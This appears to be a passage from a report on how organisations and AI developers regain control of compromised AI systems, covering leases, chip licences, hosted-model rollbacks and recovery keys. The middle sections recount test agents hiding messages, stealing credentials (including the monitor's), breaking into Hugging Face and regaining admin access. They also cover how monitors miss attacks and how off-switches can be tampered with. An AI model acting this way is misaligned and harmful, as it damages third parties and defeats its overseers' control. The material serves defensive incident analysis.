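The hospital can get better results than the table shows by renewing earlier. If servers with six-hour leases renew every 30 minutes, each has at least five and a half hours left when an outage begins, so a five-hour outage stops none of them. The longest delay is still 6 hours 20 minutes, but the average server now runs for 5 hours 45 minutes after a refusal instead of 4 hours 30 minutes. The issuer has to sign 48,000 renewals a day instead of 8,000, which is still a small load for one computer.

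Each renewal should reset the time left to six hours. If it added six hours instead, an intruder who requested one renewal a minute could accumulate 15 days of permission in an hour. CIDER's tickets do add seconds to the time remaining, so its hub has to keep track of the total.

Six hours is also a long time to let a hijacked agent order drugs. The hospital should still have the pharmacy refuse the agents' orders at once, and it should send every server a command to stop. Servers that receive the command stop within minutes, and the rest stop when their lease expires.

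### Operating licences for AI chips

The same idea developed separately in chip policy, where the aim is usually to make stolen or smuggled AI chips useless. In its January 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for the chips used in AI data centres. A security module on each chip would check that the firmware was up to date and, where required, that the chip had a current licence from its manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip.

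Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version called offline licensing, which needs no permanent internet connection. A licence is a small, numbered, signed file that gives one named chip a set allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. At start-up the chip looks for a licence with a valid signature and a higher number than any it has used before. It records the number, so that the owner can't reuse the licence, and adds the allowance to a meter that counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

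A licence measured in work doesn't suit the hospital's calculation, because it doesn't fix the time at which the chip will stop. An intruder could make the allowance last longer by running the chip at a lower clock speed, or use saved licences to keep going after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it can have more. To guarantee a stop by a certain hour, the chip needs a clock that its user can't alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock as a desirable feature of its design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

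Firmware can also be a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block controls a circuit the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data, and has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, an outside authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to the allowance. If a block's allowance runs out, the circuit it controls stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. Petrie chose this over an "off" signal because no signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

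These designs only stop a chip. They do not replace the intruder's accounts or restore the hospital's prompts, whereas CIDER's reset leads directly to a new installation. A chip licence would also give an outside issuer the power to stop the hospital's servers. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, observes that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is in effect the governing authority. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would never run again.

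### What exists and what tampering would defeat

Some of the necessary components are already on sale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain features of a chip. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrated a way to restrict use of an AI model through the security module of an Intel processor, according to a *Wired* article that CNAS excerpted. Nvidia's H100 chip can verify its firmware and reject old versions. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only trial of offline licensing would take about three months to develop.

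Chip off-switches that could withstand a determined owner are still only designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and classed embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. It rated remote disabling as politically speculative because many states would refuse to depend on a switch that someone else controls. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS licence as a proposal.

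Nvidia has built tools that track chips and isolate AI agents, but neither is a lease. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that its Fleet Intelligence tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes its Sentry platform, which can isolate an AI agent within milliseconds when the agent crosses a security boundary, rather than when a permission expires. In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 opinion column, Sharma reported knowing of no widely documented case of a major chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

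A lease is easier to defeat if the attacker can touch the machine. Anyone who opened the case could cut the wire that connects CIDER's external timer to the device's reset pin. An attacker could defeat Petrie's firmware licence by physically tampering with the meter or rolling back the memory that records used licences. The licence also fails if an attacker steals the regulator's signing key or persuades an employee of the chipmaker to sign altered firmware.

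Embedded blocks would make physical attacks much more laborious, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. But thousands of copies of one design share its mistakes. If a chip had a route for data that no block controlled, or if someone broke the signature scheme, the number of blocks would make no difference. Petrie recommends inspecting sample chips and mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. Enclosures that detect tampering would also help, although *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing ones may be inadequate for high-stakes international use.

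The hospital has an easier problem than a regulator trying to control smuggled chips. The regulator has to assume that the chip's owner is the attacker and has a laboratory and months to work. The hospital owns its servers and wants the lease to work, and its intruder is probably far away. A timer in firmware or on a cheap extra board might be enough, provided the server room is locked and the operating system can't change the timer. The hospital could also add a board to the servers it already has. A scheme built into new chips would take much longer to spread, because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, chips without the feature will remain in use for a substantial period.

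### When stopping is dangerous

With a lease, some machines will eventually stop at a bad time because of an attack or an ordinary outage, so designers have to decide what a device does when its lease lapses. Xu and colleagues say that a sensor which only sends readings to the hub can wait for the connection to return, since it is useless without one. For devices like lifts, which carry people, they propose a "safe mode", a second version of the firmware stored in memory that the main firmware can't alter. The lift would keep running with its network connection off, so an intruder could not get in remotely. After a while the device would reset and try to reach the hub again.

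At the hospital, the pharmacy could accept a server's orders only while the server's lease was valid. The pharmacy's own system would have to check this, because a compromised server might keep sending orders after its lease expired. Once staff are ordering by phone, no ward is relying on the server, so the timer can reset it.

Slowing a chip down looks like a gentler alternative. One RAND scheme, which Ansari describes, would cut chips to 1% of their computing performance when a licence expired. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose finer control by limiting a chip's access to its own memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, some of these limits cut performance by up to 80%. The effect depended on the task. Shrinking one shared memory store made a model much slower at processing its input but hardly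 slower at generating its answer, and adding delay to the same store did the reverse. Nobody has yet built the mechanism into a chip. The US government may want such a tool, since a bill reported by James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, would let it order throttling as well as shutdown.

Slowing a model down is reasonable when it is writing reports or doing research, because people get more time to investigate, but it could be disastrous when the model is controlling a moving machine. A car going 30 metres per second travels 3 metres before a model with a reaction time of a tenth of a second responds. If the chip loses 80% of its performance, the reaction takes half a second and the car travels 15 metres. At 1% of normal performance, it would travel 300 metres. A vehicle needs a separate, simpler controller that can bring it to the side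 of the road without the model, and a surgical robot needs a way to hold still and hand control to the surgeon.

Because the expiry time is known in advance, operators can avoid many of these emergencies. CIDER's firmware can check when the next reset is due and prepare for it. Similarly, a surgical robot with two hours left on its lease should not begin a three-hour operation, and a delivery vehicle should renew before it sets out. An intruder's software won't prepare for expiry, so the safe state must not depend on that software. The safe state also has to be tolerable for days, since anyone who can block the issuer's messages can keep the machine in it.

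## Taking back a model that the developer runs on its own service

Suppose the hospital group's agents sent each request over the internet to the developer's service, instead of to a model on the group's own servers. The group would still have to repair its agents' software, their link to the pharmacy, and the stock records. But the developer could replace or withdraw the model for all 20 sites at once, without waiting for a lease to expire or for the group to install anything.

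A developer can regain control of a model most directly when it runs the model on its own service. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on this in 2025 and 2026, once to undo a bad update, once to obey a government order and once to stop agents that had broken into another company.

### Withdrawing an update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

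Changing the model itself was slower, because engineers have to load different weights onto many machines while the service keeps running. OpenAI said it took a day to do this so that the service would stay stable. On Tuesday 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that all free users had been moved back to the old version overnight and that paying users would follow that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time.

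The repair took about a day, but the fault had reached users three days before OpenAI decided to act. OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests had given good results, and none of the tests that a new version had to pass measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a small group of users had tried it and liked it.

That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had introduced a training signal based on the same kind of ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to report it as a defect, so a developer that relies on complaints to trigger a rollback may leave the faulty model in service for a long time.

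The rollback also withdrew every change in the update together, before OpenAI had worked out which were to blame. Some were meant to improve the model's use of memory and fresher information, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Withdrawing everything was sensible in an emergency, since the old version was known to work. But it did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the updated model's advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had urged people towards impulsive actions.

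### Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. That Friday, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

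The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 tested how quickly a developer can take a hosted model away from all its customers, though this was not a recovery because Anthropic never lost control of the models. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison, a software developer, still had access at 9:01 p.m. and wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 p.m., and the next attempt failed at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours 38 minutes after the order arrived. The record covers only one user and doesn't show how much of that time engineers needed and how much managers and lawyers spent deciding what to do.

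Anthropic's other models kept running, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use one of them, Opus 4.8. A hospital whose agents relied on Fable 5 would have had to make that switch at ten o'clock on a Friday night. It could program the agents to switch automatically, but it would first need to test its prompts and spending limits with the older model. Otherwise the switch, like a faulty update, would take the system out of its known-good state.

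Bringing the models back took much longer. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic reopened that model to users worldwide, more than 18 days after they had lost access. The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic spent the intervening weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. This work, rather than restarting machines, caused most of the delay. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The restored service is slightly different for customers because the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

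Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. It tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and says they could find the same software vulnerabilities. Whoever was right, Anthropic could not decide by itself when service would resume.

Companies that resell access to a model add another step to taking it back. Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry all resell Claude models. On 30 June, Anthropic gave a date for Fable 5's return to its own products, but promised only to restore access on the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". A hospital that bought the model through one of them might therefore have waited longer than one that bought it directly. Developers should establish before an emergency who at each reseller can switch a model off and how to reach that person at night. Anthropic still had far more control here than over its military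 customers' copies, which it cannot switch off.

### Stopping agents that had reached another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. No customer was using these copies of the models, but OpenAI ran them on infrastructure it controlled, so in principle it could stop them at any time.

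OpenAI took weeks to realise that it should intervene. Its technical report on the incident, whose key findings the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate, lists several early signs. On 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using a shared software store to exchange messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

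The agents then used the software store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrative control of the store. The responders took it offline, kept a copy of its storage for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the known vulnerabilities fixed, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

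The responders had followed much of the usual recovery sequence but restored only the infrastructure. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training during the weeks when agents could use the store to exchange messages and reach the internet, and these agents soon found a new way to do both. Cleaning a server does little good if the model put back on it has learned from the period of compromise. The managers in charge of incident response had also not understood how important the agents' messages were, so they had no reason to look for a known-good version of the model.

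The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

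OpenAI's own response began two days later, on a Sunday, after agents had started attacking its internal systems.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
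| 20 July, first hours | Responders remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages |
| 20 July, later | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from starting, cuts off outbound network access for the research environment and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that everything using this family of research models has stopped, and lock down the weights |
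| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family still running and shuts it down |

The first shutdown came 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert, and in that time the agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised it. OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find the last running version of the model, even though the model had never left the company. A hosted model can run as many copies on many machines, so a developer needs an up-to-date list of them to know when it has stopped them all.

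The rest of the clean-up was more like ordinary server recovery. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, its database and its storage. It moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, deleted the old copies and began replacing the encryption keys. Models and tests return one at a time, each subject to review and limits on network access.

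### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI expanded a system that uses AI to monitor a model's written reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get round security. The system had mainly monitored agents that write code for OpenAI's staff, but it now also covers the training and testing of the company's most advanced models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

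When responders are unsure, the rule now requires a good reason to let a test continue. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The rule might not have changed that decision. The responders had correctly identified the source of the alert, and they might have called it a false alarm because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The rule's effect depends largely on how OpenAI defines a false alarm. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that must be escalated, and deciding who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

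An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and within 26 minutes they had posted live credentials where other agents could use them. If staff took the full 30 minutes to receive a notification and another 30 to judge it, the activity could continue for an hour. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and Axios reports that the company eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

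Automatic shutdown suits a laboratory, where a false alarm delays researchers by a few hours. At the hospital, a false alarm at 3 a.m. would leave the night staff ordering drugs by phone. The hospital might reasonably let an automatic system suspend the agents' power to place large orders, but require a person to decide on a full shutdown.

The countdown starts only if the monitor notices something. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this judgement about its own system after learning what the agents had done. Axios also reported less encouraging results from Anthropic, which designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its own monitor against them in ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. Because the attacks were designed for the test, the result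 is weak evidence of how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but it is a reason to keep other alarms.

### What remains after the model stops

An agent's software relies on the model to decide each next step, so an agent that loses its hosted model can make no new decisions. Cutting off the model doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the Hugging Face case, agents had run commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. By Dubach's count, the daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions. Somebody had to reconstruct all of them before the company could be confident about what to repair.

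The agents had also installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and only Hugging Face could remove it. Even if OpenAI had shut down every model it owned, the program would have kept checking, and anyone else who learned how to send it commands could have used it.

Credentials cause the same difficulty. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen passwords and keys. It had already replaced two of them when OpenAI found copies among files that agents had stored in an account at a third company. The match helped OpenAI and Hugging Face work out that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI also had to preserve the evidence in that account and arrange for the removal of anything publicly accessible.

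Stolen credentials could also undo a repair inside OpenAI. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the software store used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material in a storage area that anyone on the system could read, and used it to become administrators again. They did not need to keep a secret account open in the meantime. Stopping the first group would not have prevented this, because the key was still valid and others could use it.

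The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same limit when it gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability. The agents carried out malicious activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AISI could end the test on its own, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what an agent had left there. The hospital would likewise need its suppliers to agree to take back any wrong drugs already on the way.

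### Switches that stop too much

How precisely a developer can shut off a service depends on what it already knows about the people and programs using it. The order against Fable 5 concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could only safely shut the model off for everyone. To shut it off for foreign nationals alone, the company would have needed to verify its users' nationality before the order came, which means collecting a lot of personal information for an emergency that may never happen.

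OpenAI had a similar problem with its own agents. Many of its research tasks used one shared credential to reach the software store, so revoking it would have cut off well-behaved agents along with the others. During the repairs of 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped issuing the credential to new tasks. It is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent, workload or task.

Some commercial products offer finer control. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, published by TechTarget, describes two less drastic measures. A session quarantine suspends one queue of work without crashing the agent, so that staff can fix the problem and resume. A circuit breaker automatically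 stops an activity that passes a set limit, for example on spending. With controls like these, the hospital could suspend the orders from one ward's agent while the agents on other wards kept working.

A narrow stop is risky when nobody yet knows how far the problem has spread. OpenAI's agents had shared tools and stolen credentials with one another, so stopping only the agent that set off the alert would have left others with the same access. It is safer then to stop a large group first and readmit its members as investigators clear them. OpenAI did roughly this, which kept some lower-risk tests switched off for longer.

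### The NCSC's advice on emergency controls

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice, based on its own research, for organisations that give AI agents a lot of autonomy. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants operators always to be able to "pull the plug" as soon as anyone detects or reports an incident. Ending the agent's program may not be enough, so operators should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its connection to the model that directs it.

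This last control is especially useful to customers of a hosted model, because either side can use it without waiting for the other. The developer can refuse the hospital's requests, and the hospital can block its agents from reaching the developer's service. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the NCSC recommends running the agents, the model and the supporting infrastructure separately where possible. Someone can then cut a connection without taking down everything else.

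Several other recommended measures make a stop more precise or leave less to clean up. Each agent should have its own identity, which avoids the shared-credential problem that OpenAI had. Credentials should last for the shortest practical time, and a separate program can add them to an agent's requests so that the agent never sees them and cannot pass them on. Named people should be responsible for each agent's activity, and logs should be protected against alteration so that investigators can trust them.

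The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to identify who runs the agents they encounter, for example by looking up the agents' internet address. Hugging Face did not know for a week after cutting off its attackers that OpenAI was running them. A clear label might have led Hugging Face to call OpenAI much earlier, but only if the label stayed attached to the agents' traffic, some of which went through other companies' services.

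None of this advice comes with evidence of how well it works in a real emergency, and the NCSC expects good practice to change. One of its simplest suggestions is to run autonomous agents only during office hours at first, when more people are available to intervene. That would exclude times such as the Saturday when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The NCSC suggests allowing nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

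## Why a recovery mechanism is also a backdoor

The NCSC wants operators always to be able to pull the plug on an AI agent. Anyone who stole that ability could pull the plug too, and a mechanism that can also reinstall software would give a thief far more. The argument that recovery is a backdoor has three steps:

1. Recovery has to work while the wrong person holds administrative control, so it has to override the administrator accounts.
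2. A server obeys a recovery order because the order carries the right signature. It cannot check who signed the order or why.
3. Anyone who obtains the recovery key, or finds a flaw that makes the key unnecessary, can therefore override the administrators, including the rightful ones.

An engineer with the recovery key could retake the hospital group's 1,000 servers from an intruder, but a thief with a copy of the key could also take them from the hospital group, and its engineers couldn't stop the thief by changing their passwords.

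A recovery mechanism adds a way to take control of the system. How likely anyone is to use it, and how much they would control if they did, depends on the design.

### Overriding the administrators

Some recovery mechanisms don't need to override anyone. If the hospital's only administrator leaves without sharing the password, nobody resists the recovery, so a spare administrator account with its password in a sealed envelope is enough. If someone steals the envelope, the engineers can delete the account. An intruder could delete it too, so it offers no protection against a hostile administrator.

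Protecting a system against a hostile administrator requires a mechanism that administrators can't remove. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued against giving police guaranteed access to encrypted data, comparing it to requiring that all aircraft be controllable from the ground. Ground control would help against a hijacker or a suicidal pilot, but the paper considered the risks massive. A ground station could also overrule every honest pilot, so it would be a very attractive target.

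Most servers already contain such hardware, called a baseboard management controller, which can restart and reinstall a server whatever its operating system is doing. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in widely used controller software from the firmware maker AMI. An attacker who could reach an affected controller over the network could become its administrator without a password.

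According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker could use the flaw to control the server, install malicious software beneath its operating system, alter its firmware or permanently damage its hardware. They could also make the server restart endlessly, and staff might have to go to the machine to stop it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA later confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 25 June 2025, according to NIST's vulnerability database. It was the first management-controller flaw on that list.

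AMI had released a fix by 11 March, but server makers then had to build it into their own updates. Eclypsium warned that installing the fix means taking the device out of service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The hospital would have to interrupt the pharmacy's ordering to repair a controller that appeared to be working normally, so it might delay the repair.

### What a stolen key can do

A single stolen key can give attackers access to many organisations' data. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 to produce tokens, which show an email service that a user has logged in. With the key, they could make tokens for other people's accounts.

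The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's business email service accept it too. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could get into essentially any account on that service, anywhere in the world. They read the US Commerce Secretary's email and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

This key was for logging in rather than recovery, and it gave access to email rather than control of machines. But it worked as the backdoor argument describes. Microsoft's service checked the signature and found it valid, so the victim's password made no difference.

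Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced these keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. A hospital would be similarly tempted to put off replacing its recovery key, because nobody needs the key in an ordinary week and a mistake during replacement could leave 1,000 servers unrecoverable. Until the key is replaced, any stolen copy keeps working.

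### Disclosing the mechanism

People who want a recovery mechanism may object to calling it a "backdoor", since they intend to make its existence public. James Comey, then director of the FBI, made this objection when he asked for access to encrypted communications. "We want to use the front door, with clarity and transparency," he said. Abelson and colleagues replied that an attacker who obtained the police's keys would have the same access as the police. The flaw in AMI's controllers supports their argument, because the controllers' remote management was never a secret.

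Disclosure helps the owner protect the mechanism, because an operator that knows about a feature can at least monitor it. In 2003, an upgrade added a wiretapping feature to a telephone switch belonging to Vodafone Greece. The company hadn't bought the feature, so it didn't have the tools to audit the feature's use. Someone without legal authority then used it to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The company discovered this only when some text messages weren't delivered, and nobody has identified the culprits.

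Disclosure also lets outsiders look for faults. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications and send a locked copy of each conversation's key that investigators could open. The National Security Agency, which designed the encryption, gave the researcher Matt Blaze sample devices and agreed that he could publish his findings. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze recalls discovering that a user could replace the locked copy with a worthless one that the receiving chip would accept. The conversation would stay encrypted, but investigators couldn't read it.

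The flaw let users escape the government's access, but it didn't let outsiders listen in. NIST responded in 1994 that government researchers had known this was possible and accepted it because it would take a user substantial time and trouble. A recovery mechanism can fail in the same way. If an intruder can make a server falsely report a successful recovery, the hospital can't use its recovery key, but a thief could still steal it.

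The case against police access doesn't apply in full to recovery. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues said that police would need access too quickly for either. The hospital may need its recovery key only once in several years, so it can do both. Abelson and colleagues also noted that many companies already keep spare keys to their own encrypted data, and this works tolerably well inside one company. They expected much worse problems if thousands of police forces in different countries needed access to everyone's devices.

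### Giving each machine its own key

If all 1,000 servers share a single key, one theft compromises all of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies limit each key to one customer, and reported that Oracle's cloud service already required each customer to have its own pair of keys. The hospital could similarly have a separate recovery key for each site or server.

Suppose a single key has a 0.1% chance of theft each year, and the hospital replaces it with 20 keys, one per site. If each new key has the same chance of theft and thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one key in a year is:

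$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{20} \approx 2\%$$

With separate keys, a theft is about 20 times as likely, but each theft exposes only 50 servers instead of 1,000, so the average number of servers exposed per year is still one. Separate keys are still better for the hospital, because if one site fails, the other 19 can take some of its patients, while if all 20 fail together, there may be nobody able to help.

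This works only if the keys are stored separately. Every Clipper chip had its own key, and two agencies each held half of it. Blaze still considered the growing database of keys a fundamental problem, because it would attract eavesdroppers. If the hospital put all 20 keys in one safe at head office, a thief would again need only one break-in. Separate keys also don't protect against a flaw in the recovery software, since all 1,000 servers run the same copy of it.

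### Recording every use in public

The hospital could also make its servers reject any recovery order that doesn't appear in a public log that nobody can alter. A thief would then have to post the order where anyone could see it before the servers would accept it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended something similar for logins, in which a service keeps a record of every token it issues and accepts only tokens on that record. Google had reworked its system to rely on such records as far as possible. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued, so the hackers could forge them without leaving a trace in the system that issued real ones.

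A log entry gives a warning, but the hospital needs time to act on it. Servers might wait two hours after a recovery order appears in the log so that someone can cancel it. Ordinary administrators must not have the power to cancel, since an intruder with their accounts would cancel the hospital's genuine recovery orders. The wait also gives an intruder two hours' notice of a genuine recovery, so the pharmacy should start refusing the agents' orders before anyone publishes the recovery order. An intruder who controls a site's router could also block recovery there by cutting the servers off from the log, because servers that can't reach the log won't accept any recovery order.

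Somebody also has to read the log. The State Department discovered the Microsoft break-in because its staff had written an alert based on records of who opened which mailbox, but the alerts came on 16 June 2023, a month after the earliest break-in that Microsoft had identified. Microsoft provided those records only to customers who paid for a premium service, so many victims had no way to notice the break-in. The records showed what had happened to the mailboxes, whatever method the hackers had used. The hospital should likewise record each time a server restarts or reinstalls its software, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a management controller can do either without publishing an order.

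### What the mechanism has the power to do

Limiting what a recovery key can do is the most effective way to reduce the harm if someone steals it. The table compares three levels of power the key could have.

| Power of the recovery key | What the hospital can do with it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only | Halt the servers while it arranges repairs | Cause outages at a time of the thief's choosing |
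| Restore one fixed, signed version | Replace the intruder's software with known software | Cause outages, erase recent work and bring back old flaws |
| Install anything | Repair almost any fault, including one nobody foresaw | Take over the servers completely and lock the hospital out |

A key that can only stop servers doesn't let a thief read patient records or make the agents order drugs. The thief could still demand money to end an outage, or time it to coincide with a major accident. The damage depends largely on how well the wards can manage without the system, so the key is less useful to the thief if pharmacists have practised ordering by phone. Limiting the key to stopping servers also makes it less useful to the hospital, because stopping them doesn't remove the intruder.

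A key that can restore one fixed version is more useful, and a thief still can't use it to run their own software. But restoring a server erases whatever has changed since that version was made. A thief who had broken in by another route could use the key to destroy evidence of the break-in. The thief could also use it to reopen any security hole that a later release had closed.

The restored version also has to recognise somebody as its administrator. If it comes with a standard password that many people know, anyone who can trigger a restoration can log in afterwards. It should accept only a credential that the hospital keeps separately from the recovery key. A thief would then need both the key and the credential to gain control, and could only cause disruption with the key alone.

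No version can stay in use forever. When a serious flaw appears, someone has to sign a replacement, and whoever can both sign versions and order their installation can install anything. The hospital can't eliminate these two powers, but it can divide them so that only the developer signs versions and only the hospital orders their installation.

Stealing the key amounts to a full takeover by itself only if the key can install anything. The thief could then give the agents new instructions, copy the patient records or replace the model with one that misbehaves when it reads a certain phrase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers this last attack already technically feasible. The thief could also replace the list of keys that the servers trust, so that the hospital's recovery key stopped working. A management controller like those affected by CVE-2024-54085 has roughly the same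 power as such a key, which is why a flaw in one is so serious.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The best-known public dispute over such powers concerns Nvidia's H20 AI chips. China's internet regulator summoned the company over them in the summer of 2025. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. US policymakers were then considering requiring such features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

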